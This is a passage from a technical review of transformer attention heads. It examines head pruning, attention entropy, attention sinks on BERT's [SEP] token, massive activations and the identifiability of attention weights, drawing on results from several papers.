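Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from trained models without further training. In a large English-French translation model, removing a single encoder head changed the BLEU score significantly for only 8 of the 96 heads, and 4 of those 8 removals improved the score. In a BERT-base model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they could remove all but the best head from any single layer without a significant loss of accuracy.

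A small loss from one removal doesn't mean that the function is unimportant, because another head may perform it too. Voita and colleagues found several heads for the same grammatical relation. Michel and colleagues therefore also removed many heads at once, in order of a gradient-based score:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The variable $\xi_h$ multiplies the head's output and is normally 1, and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's loss on example $x$. A high score means that a small change in the head's strength would change the loss a lot. In this order, they could remove about 20% of all heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT before performance dropped sharply. For three other tasks, BERT could lose 50% to 60% of its heads. These shares are well below the 79% of encoder heads that Voita and colleagues removed, probably largely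 because the remaining heads had no chance to adapt.

Michel and colleagues didn't measure entropy, so we can't tell from their results whether the dispensable heads are focused or broad. Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021), in *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, tested confidence as a guide to pruning. Their model translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English. In its encoder, removing the least confident heads first did less damage than removing heads at random, and confidence worked best of the three measures based on attention weights.

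However, selecting heads by their measured effect worked even better. Kim and colleagues repeatedly removed the head whose loss lowered BLEU the least, which meant translating the development set almost 96² times. They also note that confidence depends on sentence length, so a ranking of heads based on short sentences may not hold for long ones.

For the heads that connect the decoder to the encoder, a measure called coverage was a better guide than confidence. Kim and colleagues calculate coverage by squaring the attention that each source token receives and adding up the squares. Because the total attention is fixed, the result is largest when all the attention goes to a single token. High coverage therefore seems to indicate concentrated attention, although they describe the measure as showing whether a head attends to the whole input. The finding thus doesn't seem to be evidence that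 broad attention is useful in these heads.

Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on BERT itself in *Entropy Meets Importance*. They removed heads from fine-tuned BERT-base models in several orders and averaged the scores over eight language tasks. The full models averaged 86.80.

| Heads removed | At random | Lowest entropy first | Lowest gradient score first |
|---|---|---|---|
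| 10% | 85.67 | 86.01 | 86.42 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 73.64 | 84.47 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 66.44 | 79.50 |

Removing the most focused heads first is slightly better than removing heads at random when 10% of heads are removed, although it should be clearly worse from the start if those heads are the most important. At 30% it is much worse, which suggests that focused heads do matter as a group. At 50% it is better on five of the eight tasks, and only large losses on the other three bring its average down.

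The order of removal also affects how many heads each layer loses. BERT's focused heads may cluster in certain layers, so removing them first could empty those layers, while random removal would take a few heads from every layer. Choi and colleagues also don't report results for removing the broadest heads first, which would be the most useful comparison.

Combining the two measures works a little better than using the gradient score alone. Choi and colleagues keep heads with a high gradient score or low entropy, which raises the average by 0.08 points at 10% pruning, 0.73 at 30% and 1.93 at 50%. They tune the balance between the measures for each task and pruning level, which may explain part of the gain. Entropy still seems to add some information about which heads to keep, though it is a poor guide on its own.

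Focused heads appear more important in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), which first trains a model on abstract data, then transfers some of its attention heads to a model that learns another task. Transferring only the three heads with the lowest entropy works as well as transferring all of them, or better, whereas transferring the three with the highest entropy brings no benefit. The result holds over 10 random seeds.

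This may be because the heads with the highest entropy learned the least from the abstract data, since untrained heads have nearly even attention. Transferring them would then be much like starting from random weights. The experiment shows which heads account for the benefits of one kind of training, but a head with broad attention that has learned something useful could still be important.

### Whether broad heads only average the text

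The corresponding claim about broad heads is that they do little more than average the text. Clark and colleagues found that BERT's broadest heads typically give no word more than 10% of their attention. They describe the output of these heads as roughly a "bag-of-vectors" representation of the sentence, meaning that each head adds up the value vectors in similar proportions without preserving their order.

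This description is accurate for a head with nearly even attention. In BERT's first layer, such a head gives almost the same output for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The input includes position vectors, but the sum of the word and position vectors is the same for both sentences.

But a head that gives each word at most 10% of its attention doesn't necessarily attend evenly. In a text of 128 tokens, it may spread its attention over nearly the whole text, or it may divide it among 10 tokens, which could be all the nouns or all the words about money. Entropy distinguishes the two cases, and the bag-of-vectors reading is much safer when the attention covers nearly the whole text.

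A head that attends equally to every token can still be useful, because it transforms each token before averaging. Suppose one entry of the value vector is 1 for past-tense verbs and 0 for all other tokens. The average of that entry is then the fraction of tokens that are past-tense verbs. Other entries could track the text's topic, language or formality in the same way. These are properties of the whole text, so no single token is the right one to attend to.

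This might explain why the broadest heads are in BERT's first layer. Tokens enter that layer without any information about the other words, and a broad average gives each of them a summary of the context. For example, a summary that reflects words about rivers could help later layers interpret "bank". But single words become hard to recover, since each contributes less than 1% of an even average over 128 tokens. A model can't use an even average to identify which verb an object belongs to, however well it transforms the tokens.

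Chen and colleagues go further and argue that high-entropy heads are the important ones. In Qwen3-0.6B, they classed a head as high-entropy if the normalised entropy of the final token's attention was above 0.5 in all 11 of their tasks, and as low-entropy if it was below 0.06. Four heads met the first condition and three the second. They then switched off each group and, for comparison, four random sets of three or four heads:

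| Task | Full model | High-entropy heads off | Low-entropy heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 27.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 to 25.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 32.0 | 7.0 | 29.0 | 27.0 to 37.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.5 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 45.5 to 50.5 |
| NarrativeQA (questions on long texts) | 13.7 | 11.0 | 14.2 | 12.2 to 14.5 |
| NIAH_MK (finding a fact in a long text) | 81.0 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 72.0 to 84.0 |

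The losses on the first three tasks are far too large to be chance and are strong evidence against the view that high-entropy heads are merely noise. It is less clear that the heads' high entropy explains the losses. Three of the four high-entropy heads are in the first layer, and the random sets match them in the number of heads and layers but not in depth. Only one random set contains any first-layer heads, and it has just one. Switching off three of the 16 heads in the first layer might do this much damage whatever their entropy, because every later layer builds on the first layer's output.

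One of the random sets mistakenly includes the fourth high-entropy head, head 6 of layer 2, although Chen and colleagues say they excluded it. Switching off that set left the GSM8K score unchanged at 32, so the damage must come from the three first-layer heads, alone or in combination with the fourth. The obvious control would be to switch off three first-layer heads with lower entropy.

"High entropy" also has a fairly weak meaning here. GSM8K questions average 78 tokens, and at that length a normalised entropy of 0.5 corresponds to only about 9 effective tokens. Chen and colleagues observe that these heads attend selectively to relevant tokens across the text, rather than evenly. Such a head does not treat the text as a bag of vectors, so its importance is little evidence about heads with nearly even attention.

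In another experiment, they trained LLaMA-style decoders with 573 million parameters and applied two heads of one layer a second time to the updated vectors. This lowered perplexity from 23.97 to between 23.45 and 23.50 for the heads with the highest entropy, depending on the layer, and to between 23.50 and 23.80 for those with the lowest. The high-entropy heads did better in all three layers tested, but in layers 2 and 8 the difference was 0.05 or less, which could easily be chance if each result comes from a single training run. In layer 16, the last, it was 0.29. Repeating the focused heads also lowered perplexity in every layer, so they were useful too.

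## Attention to separator tokens and heads that do nothing

A head can have a high maximum weight when no token is relevant to its function. Each token's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head that links objects to their verbs must also assign weights for words that aren't objects, such as "the" and "slowly". If those weights go to ordinary words, the head mixes irrelevant content into the attending token's vector. Putting them on a token whose transformed vector $f(x)$ is close to zero does less harm, because the head's output is then also close to zero and the residual connection carries the attending token's vector forward almost unchanged.

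Researchers call this state a no-op, after the computer instruction that does nothing. A head in this state has low entropy and a high maximum weight, as does a head that attends mainly to one relevant word.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove how short the attended token's vector has to be. Suppose a query token gives at least $1-\epsilon$ of its weight to token $s$, no transformed vector is longer than $V$, and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$. Then

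$$\|f(x_s)\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

The other tokens can contribute at most $\epsilon V$, so they can cancel at most that much of what $s$ contributes. With a weight of 0.88 on $s$, the output can be exactly zero only if the value vector of $s$ is at most 14% as long as the longest one. With a weight of 0.5, there is no such restriction because the other tokens could cancel the entire contribution of $s$. In BERT's layers 6 to 10, [SEP] receives over half of the attention on average, which is too little to tell from the weights alone whether those heads are idle.

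### The case for the no-op in BERT

Clark and colleagues proposed the no-op explanation for attention to [SEP] after considering whether [SEP] instead gathers a summary of its segment for other tokens to read. If it did, [SEP] should attend broadly over the segment, but it gives more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP].

The second piece of evidence comes from heads with a known function. In the direct-object head 8-10, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP], as expected if attention goes to [SEP] when a head's function doesn't apply. This evidence is qualitative because it comes from inspecting example plots rather than from a count over all heads.

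For a third piece of evidence, Clark and colleagues tested how much changing BERT's attention to [SEP] would affect its predictions. They computed the gradient of the masked-word loss with respect to each attention weight, which shows how fast the loss would change if that weight changed. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] become very small.

It helps to write this gradient out. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output for token $i$, then

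$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot f(x_j)$$

A short vector $f(x_j)$ makes the gradient small, which is consistent with the no-op explanation. But the gradient is also small when $f(x_j)$ is long and points in a direction that doesn't affect the loss, or when the loss hardly depends on the head.

Clark and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's outputs. The gradient measures the effect of changing one attention weight while the others stay fixed, but a head's weights sum to 1, so attending less to [SEP] means attending more to something else. Moving 0.5 of a token's attention from [SEP] to a verb changes the head's output by half the difference between their transformed vectors, which could be large. The small gradients suggest that [SEP] contributes little, but not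 that the model would do as well without such a token to attend to.

### Measuring contributions instead of weights

Clark and colleagues' argument depends on how much each token contributes to a head's output, which Kobayashi and colleagues measured. A head's output is the sum of the vectors $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, so their norm-based analysis measures token $j$'s contribution by the length of its vector, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. Weight-based analysis uses only $\alpha_{ij}$, which in effect assumes that all the transformed vectors $f(x_j)$ are about equally long.

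The vectors $f(x)$ that an attention head weights and sums vary in length. Kobayashi and colleagues measured this by running uncased BERT-base on Clark and colleagues' data, 992 sequences with an average of 122 tokens. Within a head, the standard deviation of $\|f(x)\|$ is on average 22% of its mean. In head 2-4, where the lengths vary most, they range from 0.96 to 12.66, so one token can contribute a vector 13 times as long as another token with the same attention weight.

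The two analyses give opposite pictures of the token types. By weight, [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas stand out, as Clark and colleagues had found. By norm, these tokens contribute little, and most of what the heads collect comes from ordinary tokens. The reversal happens because large weights tend to fall on short vectors:

| Token type | Rank correlation between weight and length of $f(x)$ |
|---|---|
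| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Periods and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The strong correlation of −0.69 must arise mainly from differences between heads, layers and texts. Within a given head and text, the transformed vector of a [SEP] token is the same for every query token, so BERT can't shorten it only for the words that attend to it heavily. Kobayashi and colleagues' head-by-head comparison shows that most heads that send a lot of attention to [SEP] also give it a short vector, as the no-op hypothesis predicts.

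Word frequency is a possible alternative explanation. Frequent words generally have shorter transformed vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector is 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight is only 0.06. Among BERT's roughly 30,000 vocabulary items, the period ranks 2nd in frequency, the comma 3rd, [SEP] 28th and [CLS] 50th, so all four should have short vectors anyway. But frequency can't explain why the vector of [SEP] is shortest in the heads that attend to it most, because [SEP] is equally frequent in all heads.

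The norm-based analysis overstates the joint effect of many contributions because it adds up their lengths, while vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. A hundred contributions of length 0.01 in unrelated directions add up to a vector of length 0.1, not 1. A text of 122 tokens has over 100 ordinary tokens and only two [SEP] tokens, so adding lengths exaggerates the share of ordinary tokens. The correlations in the table don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

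Word alignment also provides some independent support for using norms. In a German-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues recovered more accurate alignments from the norms than from the weights. However, Rogers and colleagues cite a finding by Prasanna and colleagues (2020) that most of BERT's important heads show no interpretable pattern, even with norms.

### What heads do to reach zero

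The softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a head can ignore 126 words only by pushing their scores far below the score of [SEP]. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) argue in *Quantizable Transformers* that this produces extreme values elsewhere in BERT. They fine-tuned BERT-base to judge whether one sentence follows from another and recorded outliers, defined as values more than six standard deviations from the mean, in the output of the feed-forward blocks of layers 10 and 11. More than 97% of the outliers were at the positions of [SEP], periods and commas, and they occurred in only a few of the 768 entries of a token's vector. In larger models, researchers call such extreme values massive activations.

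Bondarenko and colleagues then examined the head they matched to the worst-affected entry. It often gives nearly all of its attention to [SEP] and punctuation, whose value vectors are small, so the token's representation barely changes. In other examples it gives much of its attention to these tokens but some to others, which partially updates the representation. A head with a peak weight of 0.6 on [SEP] may therefore still change the representation meaningfully through the other 0.4.

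In their explanation of the outliers, the head needs a very wide range of scores to give the other words almost no attention. The normalisation step between layers keeps vectors at a moderate size, so the previous layer's feed-forward block has to produce an enormous value for enough of it to remain afterwards. Because the softmax's output can approach zero but never reach it, training keeps pushing that value up.

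This account makes a prediction: a BERT that can produce exact zeros should not need the outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues tested it by training BERT-base on texts of at most 128 tokens with a clipped softmax, which stretches the weights slightly and then cuts them off at 0 and 1:

$$\alpha' = \mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\alpha+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big)$$

| Setting | Weights that become exactly 0 | Largest activation | Perplexity |
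|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax ($\gamma=0$, $\zeta=1$) | None | 735 | 4.49 |
| $\gamma=0$, $\zeta=1.03$ (allows exact ones) | None | 741 | 4.49 |
| $\gamma=-0.003$, $\zeta=1$ | Below 0.003 | 688 | 4.46 |
| $\gamma=-0.03$, $\zeta=1$ | Below 0.029 | 20 | 4.41 |

Letting attention weights reach exactly zero removes nearly all of the outliers if the cut-off is high enough, and BERT predicts masked words slightly better, whereas allowing exact ones makes no difference. The effect of the zeros is the best causal evidence for the no-op in an encoder. It isn't quite conclusive, because clipped weights also pass on no gradient, which by itself would stop the outliers from growing.

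In the clipped model, a row that spreads attention evenly over 128 tokens has weights of 0.008. These are all below the 0.029 threshold, so clipping sets them to zero and the head outputs nothing. An idle head in this model could therefore have maximum entropy before clipping, whereas an idle head in the ordinary BERT has low entropy. Low entropy is a sign of idleness only because the ordinary softmax gives heads no better way to do nothing.

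### What attention to [SEP] does to entropy

Take a text of 127 tokens with a single [SEP]. A head gives 0.88 of a word's attention to [SEP] and spreads the rest evenly over the other 126 tokens. The entropy is

$$H = -0.88\ln 0.88 - 0.12\ln 0.12 + 0.12\ln 126 = 0.95$$

Now drop [SEP] and rescale the other weights to sum to 1. They are all equal, so the entropy is ln 126, or 4.84 nats. The same row has gone from very focused attention to the broadest possible:

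| Measured on | Largest share | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.88 | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| Weights without [SEP], rescaled | 0.008 | 4.84 | 126 |
| Lengths of contributions, rescaled | 0.42 | 3.47 | 32 |

The last row applies the norm-based analysis and assumes that the vector of [SEP] is a tenth as long as every other vector. [SEP] then accounts for 42% of the total length instead of 88%. (If the text had two [SEP] tokens that shared the 0.88 evenly, the entropy of all weights would be 1.56 nats.)

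The formula that split a row's entropy into the top token and the rest also works for [SEP] when a text has only one. The share $s$ that [SEP] receives replaces $p$, and $H_{\text{words}}$, the entropy of the remaining weights after rescaling, replaces $H_{\text{rest}}$. A change in $s$ alone can therefore create a dip in a layer curve. Suppose that $H_{\text{words}}$ is 4 nats in three layers and that [SEP] receives 10% of the attention in the first, 60% in the second and 30% in the third. The entropies are 3.93, 2.27 and 3.41 nats. The curve falls and recovers, although attention among the words is equally broad in all three layers. Since [SEP] dominates BERT's middle layers, it is necessary to check $H_{\text{words}}$ before reading a dip there as a sign that those layers focus on particular words.

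Dropping [SEP] is legitimate when the question is which word a head picks out, given that it picks one, as in the tests of grammar in the previous section. It is also legitimate when the weights are input for something that concerns only the words. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) makes this case for NLLB-200, a translation model in which language tags and punctuation draw much of the attention. The paper argues that anyone who uses the weights to align words, compare sentences or draw attention maps has to filter out these tokens, whatever they believe about attention as an explanation, and this seems right for those purposes.

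Dropping [SEP] and rescaling the remaining weights is misleading when the question is what a head does. In the example, rescaling multiplies the weights on words by more than eight, so a nearly idle head appears to attend broadly to the whole text. This hides whether the head is working or idle, which is perhaps the most important fact about the row. If the 0.12 were divided unevenly among the words for some trivial reason, the rescaled row would also show a preference that has almost no effect on the token's vector.

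A good report would give the share $s$ and $H_{\text{words}}$ separately, along with the length of the head's output if the value vectors are available. Averages of $H_{\text{words}}$ should also weight each row by $1-s$. Suppose a head is active for 5 tokens in 100, with $s = 0.1$, and idle for the other 95, with $s = 0.88$. Weighting raises the active rows' combined weight in the average from 5% to 28%.

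Researchers who drop [SEP] must also decide whether to drop periods and commas, which attract much of the attention in BERT's last layers. As with [SEP], their vectors tend to be shorter where their attention weights are larger, but the correlation is much weaker, at −0.25. Some heads may well attend to commas for their grammatical role, so dropping punctuation by default is harder to justify than dropping [SEP].

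### Attention sinks in other models

BERT's [SEP] was an early example of an "attention sink". *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term for decoders, where the sink is usually the first token of the text. Its appendix reports that [SEP] is a sink in most layers of BERT-base, but shows attention maps for only one sentence. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, the first token frequently receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and similar models. A decoder's average maximum attention weight therefore mostly reflects how much attention its sink receives.

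Definitions of a sink differ, and some don't transfer to encoders. Under one criterion in the survey, a token is a sink if the total attention it receives is more than $\tau$ times the average, and one study sets $\tau$ to 1,000. Each token gives out attention that sums to 1, so the average total received is also 1, and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the text. At that threshold, a text needs more than 1,000 tokens to have a sink, so BERT, which accepts at most 512, could never have one.

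The position of the sink also differs between decoders and BERT. In a decoder, the first token is the only one that every token can attend to. In BERT, any token could have served as the sink, and [SEP] is well suited because every input contains it and the training program never masks it.

Most research on why sinks form concerns decoders. Some of the proposed explanations are compatible with each other, and some describe the same thing at different scales.

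The no-op account of idle heads also fits decoders well. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, one of Google's decoders. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the marker at the start of the text. In the example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest, so the head does almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that switching off the heads with the strongest sinks consistently has little effect, as expected if they are mostly idle.

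**Protection against over-mixing.** Barbero and colleagues accept the no-op as a description of single heads and ask why a model would want so many of them. Every attention step mixes the tokens' vectors, and after enough layers the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. Idle heads slow this down. The paper bounds how strongly token $j$'s final vector can react to a small change in token $i$'s input:

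$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

A path is a chain of tokens, one per layer, along which the change could travel, and $\bar\alpha$ is the attention on each step, summed over heads and adjusted for the residual connection. $C$ limits how much a single layer can amplify a change. If most attention goes to the first token, the steps between other tokens have small weights, so the product of the weights along a path shrinks quickly. A decoder's first token can attend only to itself, so changes in later tokens can't spread through it.

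The experiments support this account reasonably well. When Barbero and colleagues removed the start marker in Gemma 7B, changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the other tokens' vectors much more. The account also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads whose average attention to the start marker exceeds 0.8 rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues also trained small decoders, which formed almost no sinks when trained on texts of 128 tokens but strong ones when trained on longer texts.

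Removing the marker is a less convincing test. In a small decoder trained only on texts that began with the marker, removing it cut the share of sink heads from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, but the model might have failed only because the input was unlike its training data. In a decoder trained without a fixed marker, 65% of heads formed sinks at whatever token came first.

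It is uncertain how much of this applies to BERT. [SEP] could pass information on, because it can attend to every word, but it gives over 90% of its attention to [SEP] tokens, so it takes in little from the words, much like a decoder's first token. The explanation based on text length fits BERT less well. Bondarenko and colleagues trained their BERT models on at most 128 tokens, a length at which the small decoders had almost no sinks. With the ordinary softmax, the BERT models still developed huge outliers. This evidence is indirect, since Bondarenko and colleagues didn't count the sinks, but it suggests that something besides long texts leads encoders to develop idle heads.

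Ruscio and colleagues argue that sinks provide the fixed points a model needs for measuring the directions of its vectors, and that they are not a by-product of the architecture. On this view, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa have two such points, the start marker in early layers and the end marker in later ones. Ruscio and colleagues also report that this kind of structure appears in the attention of Pythia decoders very early in training, well before performance levels off.

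The evidence for this account is mostly correlational. For example, Ruscio and colleagues measure how closely the change in each token's vector aligns with the value vector of the sink. In XLM-RoBERTa, the cosine similarity is 0.73 in the first layer, 0.98 in a middle layer and 0.93 in the last, which they take as a sign that the sink steers the other tokens. But cosine similarity ignores length. If a head gives 0.88 of its attention to a token with a short vector and spreads the rest over words whose vectors partly cancel, its output will be tiny but still point in the direction of the short vector. An idle head could therefore produce the same result as a head that uses the sink as a reference point. The paper's removal test deletes sinks from already computed attention matrices for 50 sentences and compares the matrices, so it doesn't show whether the model needs the sinks.

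**Broadcasting.** Fesser and colleagues revive an idea that Clark and colleagues rejected for [SEP], that a sink can hold information which other tokens read. They studied vision transformers, in which every image patch can attend to every other, as tokens do in BERT. A broadcasting sink has a value vector of normal length, and the head adds nearly the same vector to every token. An idle sink has a very short value vector, less than a fifth of the usual length in DINOv2-G, a large vision model. In that model, they found idle sinks mainly in early and middle layers and broadcasting sinks in deeper ones.

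They then changed the sinks and measured the effect on the final patch vectors. Setting an idle sink's value vector to zero barely changed the patch vectors, but giving the sink an ordinary value vector or blocking attention to it disrupted them. This confirms, at least for vision models, the point about Clark and colleagues' gradients that the attention a sink absorbs can be essential even when its content is worthless. Unlike idle sinks, broadcasting sinks did affect the patch vectors when their contribution was removed.

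A peak weight can't distinguish idle sinks from those that broadcast, since both attract concentrated attention. BERT's heads are closer to the idle kind on average, because their vectors for [SEP] are short, but a few of the 144 heads could still broadcast. Fesser and colleagues' intervention would be easy to repeat on BERT by zeroing the value vector of [SEP] one head at a time.

Bidirectional language models differ in how much they depend on their sinks. Diffusion language models have bidirectional attention and generate text by filling in masked tokens over many steps. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), citing Rulli and colleagues, reports that the sinks in these models move from step to step and that masking the strongest ones does little harm, whereas removing sinks from decoders can do severe damage. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that the moving sinks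 still have the smallest norm of all tokens, so they look like no-ops. Perhaps masking them does little harm because another token can easily become the sink.

### Whether sinks need massive activations

In most large decoders, the tokens with massive activations are also the attention sinks, which led many researchers to treat the two as one phenomenon. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how the activations produce the sinks. One or two early blocks write enormous values into a few entries of the first token's vector. Before the next attention step, normalisation rescales the vector, shrinking its other entries to almost zero. The resulting vector is nearly the same in every text, so the token's key is nearly constant, and heads can learn queries that reliably match it.

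But sinks don't need this mechanism. Sun and colleagues trained decoders with 7 billion parameters from scratch and changed only the normalisation:

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Share of sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but before attention only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
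| DynamicTanh, which squashes each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The massive activations largely disappear, but the sinks remain. The decoder with DynamicTanh has more sinks than the standard one, and it still uses the first token. So massive activations are one way for sinks to form, but sinks can also form in another way without them. Head size matters more. With 8 dimensions per query and key, only 4.1% of heads were sinks, compared with 37.7% at 64 dimensions, the size in BERT, and 46.0% at 128.

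These results come from decoders that normalise vectors before each block, and Sun and colleagues identify that arrangement as the reason the two phenomena occur together. BERT normalises after each block, yet Bondarenko and colleagues found its outliers on the same tokens that attract its attention. The link in BERT must therefore work somewhat differently, and neither the presence nor the absence of outliers at [SEP] proves whether a head is idle. ModernBERT normalises before its heads, so it is closer to the decoders in this respect.

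Adding gates to the architecture can also remove most of the sinks. A gate is a small learned component that can scale a head's output down to zero, which gives the head a direct way to do nothing. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, recount results by Qiu and colleagues for a decoder with 15 billion parameters. Separate gates for each head cut the attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. A gate shared by all heads also reduced the activations, but left 30.1% of the attention on the first token. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the main effect in models of about one million parameters, but those models are probably too small for the failure to count against it.

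Sun and colleagues did reproduce it. In their decoders, gates that respond to the current token's vector almost eliminated sinks and barely changed perplexity. This supports the no-op account, because heads stop using a sink once they have another way to add almost nothing to the output. It fits equally well with the idea that sinks protect against over-mixing, since a closed gate prevents mixing just as well. It fits less well with the claim that models need sinks as reference points, unless the gated models set up reference points that don't show in the attention weights. In Fesser and colleagues' vision models, gates removed the idle sinks but increased the number of broadcasting ones, so a low-entropy head in a gated model is less likely to be idle than one in BERT.

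## Why the weights do not fix what a head contributes

A large weight on [SEP] often has little effect because [SEP] has a short transformed vector. But even if all the vectors were equally long, the weights would not determine a head's contribution, because different weights can give exactly the same output. In deeper layers, the vectors a head mixes also already contain information from the rest of the text. The head's output then passes through the remaining steps of the layer, which can change how much of it remains.

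### Different weights with the same output

Take a head whose value vectors have only one number each, and a text of three tokens with the values 0, 1 and 2. The head outputs the weighted average of these values:

| Weights | Output | Entropy (nats) | Peak weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.33 |

The later layers receive the same number in all three cases, although entropy runs from its minimum to its maximum. (A softmax can only approximate the zeros.)

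Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that real heads have the same problem when the text is long enough. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. To test this for one row, change each weight $\alpha_j$ by some amount $c_j$. The new weights are valid and give the same output if

$$\sum_j c_j f(x_j) = 0, \qquad \sum_j c_j = 0, \qquad \alpha_j + c_j \ge 0$$

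In BERT-base, the first condition gives 64 equations, because each $f(x_j)$ comes from a value vector of 64 numbers, and the second condition adds one more. A text of 66 or more tokens has more unknowns than equations, so it always has nonzero solutions. The third condition doesn't rule them out, since every softmax weight is above zero and can decrease slightly. Texts of up to 65 tokens normally have unique weights, but a text of 128 tokens has at least 63 independent ways to change a row without changing the output.

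The proof shows that alternative weights exist, but they may differ only slightly from the original ones. No weight can fall below zero, so if a row has a weight of 0.9 on one token, the other weights total 0.1 and can fall only slightly. The entropy can change a lot only if the large weight falls. For that to happen, the top token's transformed vector must be close to a weighted average of the other tokens' transformed vectors, as 1 is the average of 0 and 2.

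### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of each row that has no effect on the output. They split the row, a vector with $n$ entries, into two parts. One lies in the null space, which contains every list of numbers $c_j$ that satisfies the first condition above. The other, which they call the effective attention, is perpendicular to the null space. It has the smallest sum of squares of all the lists that give the same output. In the three-token example, all three rows have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4), which still gives an output of 1.

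On Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia data, effective and ordinary attention are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and become less correlated as texts get longer. Effective attention lacks ordinary attention's peak on [SEP] in BERT's middle layers and its sharp peak on punctuation between layers 10 and 12. This fits the no-op account, because if the transformed vector of [SEP] were exactly zero, any weight on [SEP] would lie in the null space and effective attention to [SEP] would be zero.

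However, effective attention depends on text length in a way that makes little sense for a measure of contribution. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that it equals the ordinary weights on short texts, whereas the vector norms they use differ from the weights at any length. In a text of 50 tokens with linearly independent vectors, [SEP] therefore keeps its full weight no matter how short its vector is.

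Effective attention can't replace the ordinary weights in an entropy curve either. Some effective attention weights can be negative or above 1, as *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) notes, so effective attention has no Shannon entropy in general. It can also give weight to tokens that have no ordinary weight. In the first row of the table, the third token has an ordinary weight of zero but the largest effective weight.

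### Attempts to make the weights unique

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that the head must also be able to produce the alternative weights. The head computes all its scores from queries and keys of 64 numbers each, so the matrix of scores has a rank of at most 64, however long the text is. Most alternative weights would require a higher rank.

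To check this, they trained a one-layer model to classify film reviews and sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 alternative attention matrices that satisfied the three conditions. All of them required scores of full rank, which the head can't produce.

This weakens Brunner and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't refute it. Randomly constructed alternatives almost always have full rank, so the experiment could easily miss special ones that a head can produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider the weights prone to being non-unique.

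A rough count suggests that those are uncommon. If the keys and values of a text stay fixed, a row depends only on the 64 numbers in the query, and it has to reproduce 64 numbers in the output. With as many unknowns as equations, we should expect isolated solutions rather than a continuous range. In the three-token example, suppose the keys are also single numbers, again 0, 1 and 2. Then only a query of 0 gives an output of 1, and it makes the weights equal.

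Bhardwaj and colleagues also redesigned the heads. They gave each head value vectors of 512 numbers, the full width of a token's vector in their model, and added the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. In a trained model with this design, the weights were unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens. The limit is below 512, probably because a longer text is more likely to contain tokens whose vectors are combinations of others. With keys of 64 numbers, the redesigned model was more accurate than the ordinary one on all ten datasets, though it had more parameters. So a model can have unique weights and still perform well, at least on simple classification tasks.

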